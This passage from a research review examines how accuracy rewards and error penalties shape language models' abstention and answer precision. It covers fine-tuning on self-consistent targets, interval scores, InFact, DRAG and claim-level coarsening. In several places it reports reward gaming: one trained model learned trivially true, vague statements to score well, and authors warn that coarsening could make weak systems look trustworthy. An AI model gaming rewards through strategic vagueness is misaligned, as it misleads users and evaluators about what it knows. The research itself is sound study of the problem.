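Kang and colleagues' explanation of how models handle unfamiliar questions gives some reason to expect vaguer answers. They argue that a model learns one default response for everything unfamiliar, the one that scores best on average across the unfamiliar training examples. In multiple-choice and trivia experiments, they gave 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if abstaining also scored −3, and abstained more often if abstaining scored 0. Such a default could make a model vague about a whole subject,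 including the few details it does know.

Chen and colleagues report a similar result. To compare with their strict reward, they trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on VeriScore, which rewards the share of claims with supporting evidence. This model learned to make "high-level, trivially true statements" instead of giving informative details. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7% to 42.2%, while the model trained on the strict reward stayed at 53.9%. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to reporting coarser claims as a general result, but the finding is based on reading examples. The VeriScore model also produced irrelevant claims, which could also have lowered its win rate.

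In an example from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the trained model's response was vaguer than the original model's on some details and more specific on another. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model gave 26 April 1738 as the founding date, John Watts as the founder, and over 170,000 as the number of emergency department visits a year. The trained model gave only a year for the founding, 1736, which is less precise but correct. It described the emergency department as one of the busiest in the city, without a number, and did not name a founder. But it also gave the hospital's exact street address, which the original model had left out. An average over the whole response could hide these changes.

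### Applying the four tests

None of these studies measured how specific the models' answers were before and after training. Ellinger and Groh did, but they fine-tuned models on target answers instead of rewarding correct ones. They also describe work in which Cohen and colleagues trained models on answers ordered from general to specific. The training replaced correct general answers with more specific ones, so it rewarded detail as well as accuracy.

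For abstention, researchers have already done most of what the four tests for strategic vagueness require.

| Test | Closest evidence on abstention or number of claims | Evidence on grain |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Chen and colleagues' model was as accurate as before when told to guess | A few examples, such as *The Hobbit* |
| Confidence | Wei and colleagues' model abstained on 84.5% of questions that almost no method answered correctly | None |
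| Control | Several studies trained copies of one model with different rewards | The copies exist, but nobody measured their grain |
| Reversal | Abstentions fell from 33.7% to 15.4% when the reward for abstaining was lower | None |

The evidence on reversal is incomplete even for abstention, because Wei and colleagues trained separate copies from the same starting point rather than retraining an already cautious model to answer again. The KnowRL runs suggest why that could be harder: a model that always refuses produces no correct answers for a new reward to reinforce.

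Researchers could study the level of detail in answers without training another model, because Amatya and colleagues have released their trained models and the biographies those models wrote. Researchers could use fixed rules to count how many birth dates give a day, only a year or only a century, and compare the counts with the untrained model's. If some dates had become less specific, they could ask the trained model for the exact day. Chen and colleagues' model would be a better subject, because its answers changed much more.

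## Teaching models to be as precise as their knowledge allows

Developers can train a model directly, without an accuracy reward, to answer "1879" when it knows only the year. Ellinger and Groh fine-tuned four models on example answers whose level of detail matched what each model seemed to know. Because they used no reward, their results show how well models can learn to match precision to confidence, but not what they would learn from a reward.

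### Targets from the model's own answers

The main questions ask when and where 1,640 prominent people were born and died. For each question, Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers from the model, and a program worked out the less precise dates each one implied. For example, 14 March 1879 implies March 1879, 1879, the 1870s and the nineteenth century. The training target was the most precise value that at least 16 of the 20 answers shared. If at least 16 answers were readable but fewer than 16 shared any one value, the target was "I don't know".

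Ellinger and Groh held out a tenth of the people from training for testing, including the film director David Lean. Before this training, Gemma 4 said Lean died on 20 April 1991, four days after the actual date. All 20 of its sampled answers had April 1991 as the month and year, and the trained model answered "April 1991".

The procedure measures agreement between samples without checking them against an answer key, so it can teach a model to repeat its own mistakes. For the chemist Harold Urey, who was also in the test group, all 20 of Gemma's samples gave 1898 as the year of birth, and so did the trained model. Urey was born in 1893, so "the 1890s" would have been right, but there was no sign in the samples that the year was doubtful.

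The targets differed greatly between models. Full dates made up 5% of the date targets for LFM2.5, the smallest model, and 59% for Gemma 4, the largest. Centuries made up 40% for LFM2.5 and 2% for Gemma 4.

Requiring 16 of the 20 answers to match was a compromise. On questions set aside for development, this produced targets for 82% of questions, while requiring all 20 to match would have produced them for only 46%.

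Many facts, such as who founded an organisation, have no ready-made scale as dates do. For these, Ellinger and Groh tested whether the model recognised the correct answers on the GRANOLA lists. They measured how likely the model was to give each correct answer and each of 20 wrong answers of the same kind and level of detail. A correct answer passed only if it was more likely than all 20 under three wordings of the question. They started with the coarsest answer on each list, moved to finer ones until one failed, and trained the model on the last one that passed.

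This strict test produced only 69 to 85 training questions per model, and most of them had the coarsest answer as the target. Passing it doesn't prove that the model could have produced the answer unaided, because recognising a name is easier than recalling it.

### What accuracy hides

To evaluate the models, Ellinger and Groh scored each answer for information as well as truth. The information gain of an answer is

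*G* = log(*N* / *n*) / log(*N* / *n*₀),

where *N* is the number of possibilities at the start, *n* is the number that the answer leaves open, and *n*₀ is the number left by the finest answer. For dates, this is the scale described earlier, on which a century scores 0.180, a year 0.539 and a day 1. For places, the starting set is the 1,092 cities in the data. Naming a country typically leaves 32 of them, which gives log(1,092 / 32) / log(1,092), or about 0.505.

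A correct answer scores *G*, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The table shows the average score, called utility, multiplied by 100. The "capped" columns show the untrained model's results when a program cuts every finer answer back to one fixed level, such as the year. Ellinger and Groh picked the level that gave the highest utility on the test questions, which makes the cap a demanding comparison.

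| Model and questions | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, capped | Accuracy, trained | Utility, untrained | Utility, capped | Utility, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5, dates | 13.8% | 87.1% | 56.0% | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3, dates | 38.4% | 74.5% | 69.5% | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5, dates | 61.0% | 84.0% | 70.1% | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4, dates | 50.0% | 83.3% | 62.6% | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |
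| LFM2.5, places | 31.1% | 58.7% | 47.6% | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3, places | 44.1% | 63.8% | 31.9% | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5, places | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.4% | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4, places | 59.5% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

Capping LFM2.5's dates at the century gave the highest accuracy in the table, but a utility of only 3.4. Correct centuries added about 16 points, and wrong answers subtracted most of that. Even if every century had been right, the utility would have been only 18. The trained model had almost the same utility with far lower accuracy, because many of its correct answers were more specific.

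The cap on Ministral's dates shows that untrained models tend to err by answering too specifically. Removing the day and month raised accuracy by 36 points, so on more than a third of the questions the model had the right year but added a wrong day or month.

Training clearly beat the best cap for Ministral on dates and for LFM2.5 and Qwen on places. Training's other three advantages for these models could be due to chance. The cap did better for Gemma.

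Extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement over the untrained models. When Ellinger and Groh trained LFM2.5 on its own ordinary answers, rewritten in the same style, its accuracy on dates fell slightly, to 12.9%. Training on the same questions with the shared values as targets raised it to 58.2%.

A model's utility can rise even when it gives less information. On places, Ministral's utility rose while its accuracy fell from 44% to 32%. The published scores imply that its wrong answers fell from 56% of questions to 6%, and that after training it left about 62% of questions unanswered. With no penalty for errors, its score would have dropped from 43.9 to 11.1. The trained model is better only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.66. Without the penalty, all four models would have scored lower on places after training.

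### Why the largest model gained least

Training helped Gemma on dates, but making the untrained model's answers no more precise than the year helped almost twice as much. On places, Gemma's utility fell by 2.7 points after training, which could be chance. Telling the untrained model to give a broader answer when unsure worked much better, with a utility of 33.0.

Gemma's samples often agreed on false details, as they did about Urey. Only 2% of its training targets were "I don't know", compared with 21% of LFM2.5's. A stricter threshold might have worked better for Gemma. Requiring all 20 samples to agree, instead of 16, raised the average utility of its targets on the development dates from 26.4 to 35.7 while covering only slightly fewer questions. But Ellinger and Groh did not retrain the model with a different threshold.

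They also tested all four models on kinds of questions that were not in the training data, such as who wrote a book or owns a building. Accuracy rose for every model, but Gemma also gave more wrong answers. Before training, it declined to answer about half of these questions and got 24% wrong. After training, it declined 3% and got 61% wrong.

Qwen's accuracy on these questions rose from 20% to 53%, but some of the new answers were barely informative. Ellinger and Groh compared the models' answers with generic ones such as "was written by an author". After training, about 19% of Qwen's answers were correct but no more specific than the generic ones. The share that was correct and more specific rose by only about 13 percentage points.

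Training generally made the models' answers coarser where the models had been less confident. On these questions, the odds that an answer became coarser were about 11 times higher for Qwen's least confident quarter of answers than for its most confident quarter. The smallest ratio was 1.3, for LFM2.5 on SimpleQA. A model that honestly expressed its uncertainty would show this pattern, but so might one that is too vague everywhere and vaguest where it is unsure.

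### Pricing information and errors

Ellinger and Groh used their utility only for evaluation, but it could also serve as a reward. The table applies it to the earlier question about a minor historical figure. The model has a 20% chance of being right about the day, 70% about the year and 98% about the century.

| Answer | No penalty for errors | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
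| Year | **0.38** | **0.23** | 0.08 |
| Century | 0.18 | 0.17 | **0.16** |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, the year scores highest. With a penalty of 1, as in Ellinger and Groh's evaluation, the century scores highest, as it does under a grader that accepts any true answer. The highest-scoring answer changes from the year to the century at a penalty of about 0.72.

The general rule is that a finer answer beats a coarser one when

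*p*(fine) / *p*(coarse) > (*G*(coarse) + *c*) / (*G*(fine) + *c*),

where *p* is the probability of being right and *c* is the penalty. For the year against the century, the right-hand side is 0.33 with no penalty and 0.77 with a penalty of 1. The model's actual ratio is 0.70 / 0.98, or 0.71, which lies between them. As the penalty grows, the right-hand side approaches 1, and the extra credit for detail stops making any difference.

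A developer who adds a bonus for informativeness therefore can't set the error penalty separately. Kalai and colleagues propose a 9-point penalty for a 90% confidence threshold. With this scale, that penalty would make "I don't know" the model's best answer, although it is 98% sure of the century, because a correct century earns only 0.18 points. It would be easier to decide first how much certainty a user would give up to get the year instead of the century, and then choose a penalty that matches.

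Another option is to make the penalty proportional to the information claimed, so that a wrong day loses 1 and a wrong century loses only 0.18. The year would then score highest, with 0.22 compared to 0.17 for the century. But getting the century wrong is usually a larger mistake than getting the day wrong, and this penalty would punish it less.

### The interval score

Forecasters have a score that takes the size of the mistake into account. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly proper scoring rules, prediction, and estimation*, discuss the interval score, which charges a forecaster for the width of a range and adds a further charge if the range misses:

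cost = width + (2 / *a*) × distance from the range to the true value.

Here *a* is the share of ranges that should miss. For an 80% range, *a* is 0.2, so missing by one year adds as much to the penalty as ten years of width. If the correct answer is 14 March 1879, the penalties are as follows.

| Answer | Width in years | Missed by | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1880 | 1 | 0.8 years | 9 |
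| the 1870s | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1889 | 1 | 9.8 years | 99 |
| the nineteenth century | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An answer that narrowly misses the year receives a slightly smaller penalty than one that gives the correct decade, and an answer that is off by ten years receives about the same penalty as one that gives the correct century.

The score also gives forecasters a reason to report the range they believe. Moving the later end of an 80% range forward by a year always adds 1 to the penalty, but removes 10 if the true date is at least a year beyond that end. So widening the range lowers the expected penalty until the forecaster thinks there is only a 10% chance that the true date is beyond the later end. The same applies to the earlier end, so the best range is one that the forecaster thinks is 80% likely to contain the true date.

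Which range scores better still depends on the required confidence. In Yaniv and Foster's example, where the United Nations had 159 members, "140–150" gets a penalty of 190 as a 90% range and "50–300" gets 250. As 95% ranges, their penalties are 370 and 250, so the wider range scores better.

Forecast ranges can have the right coverage and a narrow width on average but still be too wide in some cases and too narrow in others. Gneiting and Raftery compared three forecasting methods, which each produced 100,000 ranges that contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest ranges on average had a worse interval score than one with slightly wider ranges (10.6 compared with 9.6, where lower is better), because its ranges shrank to a single point when the outcome was most uncertain. A language model could similarly have the right accuracy and average level of detail while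 giving vague answers on topics it knows well and overly specific answers on topics it doesn't know.

The interval score works only for numerical answers, so it can't be used to compare "an Indian poet" with a name. It also fixes the confidence level in advance, so someone who knows almost nothing about a date has to give a range of perhaps a century, even if "I don't know" would be more natural.

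### Training towards finer answers

Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, started from the opposite concern, that a model asked where Barack Obama was born may say "the United States" when it could name the hospital. In the first of their two training stages, the model answers a question. If the answer is correct but coarse, they train the model on a correct answer one level finer. If the answer is wrong, they train the model to say "I don't know". They skip questions that the model already answers correctly at the finest level.

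The second stage uses a reward of 1/√*j* for a correct answer at level *j*, where level 1 is the finest, with 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. More precise correct answers get a little more reward, but the vaguer answer can still have the higher expected reward. If the list for the historical figure has only the day, the year and the century, correct answers get 1, 0.71 and 0.58. The expected rewards are then −0.60, 0.19 and 0.55, so the century has the highest. Without the penalty for errors, it would still have the highest, at 0.57 compared with 0.49 for the year.

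The trained models didn't become vague in Cohen and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the first stage had already pushed them towards detail. On GRANOLA questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and its informativeness score rose from 53 to 64. Part of the gain in informativeness comes from the gain in accuracy, because wrong answers score 0 for informativeness.

The training changed more than how specific the answers were. Two-thirds of the 3,000 questions came from datasets where a question has several answers, such as the awards a person has won, and a more informative response listed more of them. In 13% of a sample of 200 errors, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original model's. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat longer answers as more informative. On TriviaQA, it answered 47% of all questions correctly, down from 54%,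 though 70% of the answers it gave were right.

A more serious objection is that the finer answers used in the first stage could teach a model to state details it doesn't know. A model that correctly says "1879", for example, may not know the day, but it would be trained on the full date. Ellinger and Groh avoid this for dates by using only values that the model already gives consistently. Evidence from their caps and from Yona and colleagues' tests of PaLM 2 also suggests that models without this training are more often too specific than too coarse.

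### Making answers coarser afterwards

Developers can also edit a model's output without changing the model. Yona and colleagues' method, DRAG, samples several answers and asks a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them. If the samples for a birthplace are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, the result should be "Germany". If the samples have nothing useful in common, the result should be "I don't know".

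With the medium version of PaLM 2, DRAG reduced wrong answers from 50% to between 35% and 37%. Prompts that invited the model to abstain reduced errors about as much, but the model then abstained on about 20% of questions, compared with 7% with DRAG. Coarse but correct answers accounted for most of the difference.

DRAG depends on the model summarising its samples properly. In Ellinger and Groh's tests, it raised Qwen's utility on dates from 20.0 to 36.1, close to the 37.5 that training achieved, but lowered Ministral's from −23.8 to −32.6. LFM2.5 sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead of combining the answers. DRAG also needs many samples for every question, while a trained model answers once. Yona and colleagues suggest using DRAG as a reward during training, which could remove the need for repeated sampling when the model answers.

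Long responses need editing claim by claim. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) does this with a method called Selective Abstraction. The model writes a response, splits it into claims and rates its confidence in each. If its confidence in a claim is below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions and rates those too. The method keeps the most specific version that meets the threshold, or drops the claim if none does, and the model then joins the results into a new text. This applies the satisficing rule from the psychology experiments to each claim.

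To measure how much information remains in a claim, Goren and colleagues count how many people or things in the database Wikidata fit it. Of about 12.4 million people, 20,313 are listed as born in London and 135,340 as born in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 1 − log(20,313) / log(12,352,844), or 0.39, and "born in England" has a value of 0.28.

They tested five models on biographies and other factual topics, and plotted the error rate against the share of information kept. Compared with deleting doubtful claims, replacing them with less specific ones reduced the area under this curve by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for other topics.

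The method depends on how accurate the model's confidence ratings are. In ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b, a checker found no support for 81% of the original claims. With the threshold at 80, it still found none for 64%. Developers can instead check a set of example responses and choose the threshold that gives the error rate they want.

A high threshold can also remove almost all the information from an answer. In one example, a user asks why a friend hasn't replied after an argument. The original response is that the friend might be upset, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 75, this becomes "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion." Ackerman and Goldsmith's participants often preferred to say "I don't know" when no informative answer seemed likely enough to be right, but Selective Abstraction has no minimum for how informative an answer must be.

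Whether users would prefer the edited responses seems to depend on how good the originals were. Goren and colleagues had a language model judge 100 pairs for usefulness, considering both correctness and detail. It preferred the edited version in 58 and the original in 21. But for GPT-5.2, which made fewer errors than the other models, the judge preferred the original in 12 of 20 pairs and the edited version in three. In many of those 12, editing had removed details without making the response noticeably more accurate.

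In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method that keeps each claim, replaces it with one coarser version, or omits it. A separate scorer estimates how well the evidence supports each version. In their evaluation, a supported claim earns a utility of 1 in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form, an omitted claim earns 0, and an unsupported claim loses 1. They choose the scorer's thresholds on held-out examples to maximise this utility while keeping unsupported claims below about 10%.

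They applied the method to 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 had made in response to 2,280 prompts.

| Method | Claims supported | Detail kept | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Accept or reject whole responses | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Coarsen or delete, fixed thresholds | 99.3% | 86.3% | 0.852 |
| Coarsen or delete, chosen thresholds | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

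Adding coarsening to deletion raised utility by only 0.011, because the evidence supported the coarser version of only about 250 of the roughly 900 unsupported claims.

Huang and colleagues warn that people could use such editing to make weak systems look trustworthy by making their answers vaguer. They recommend reporting how much detail remains alongside the share of claims that are supported. For example, the fixed thresholds gave the highest share of supported claims but, judging from the published totals, made about 2,100 claims less specific, more than eight times as many as needed it.
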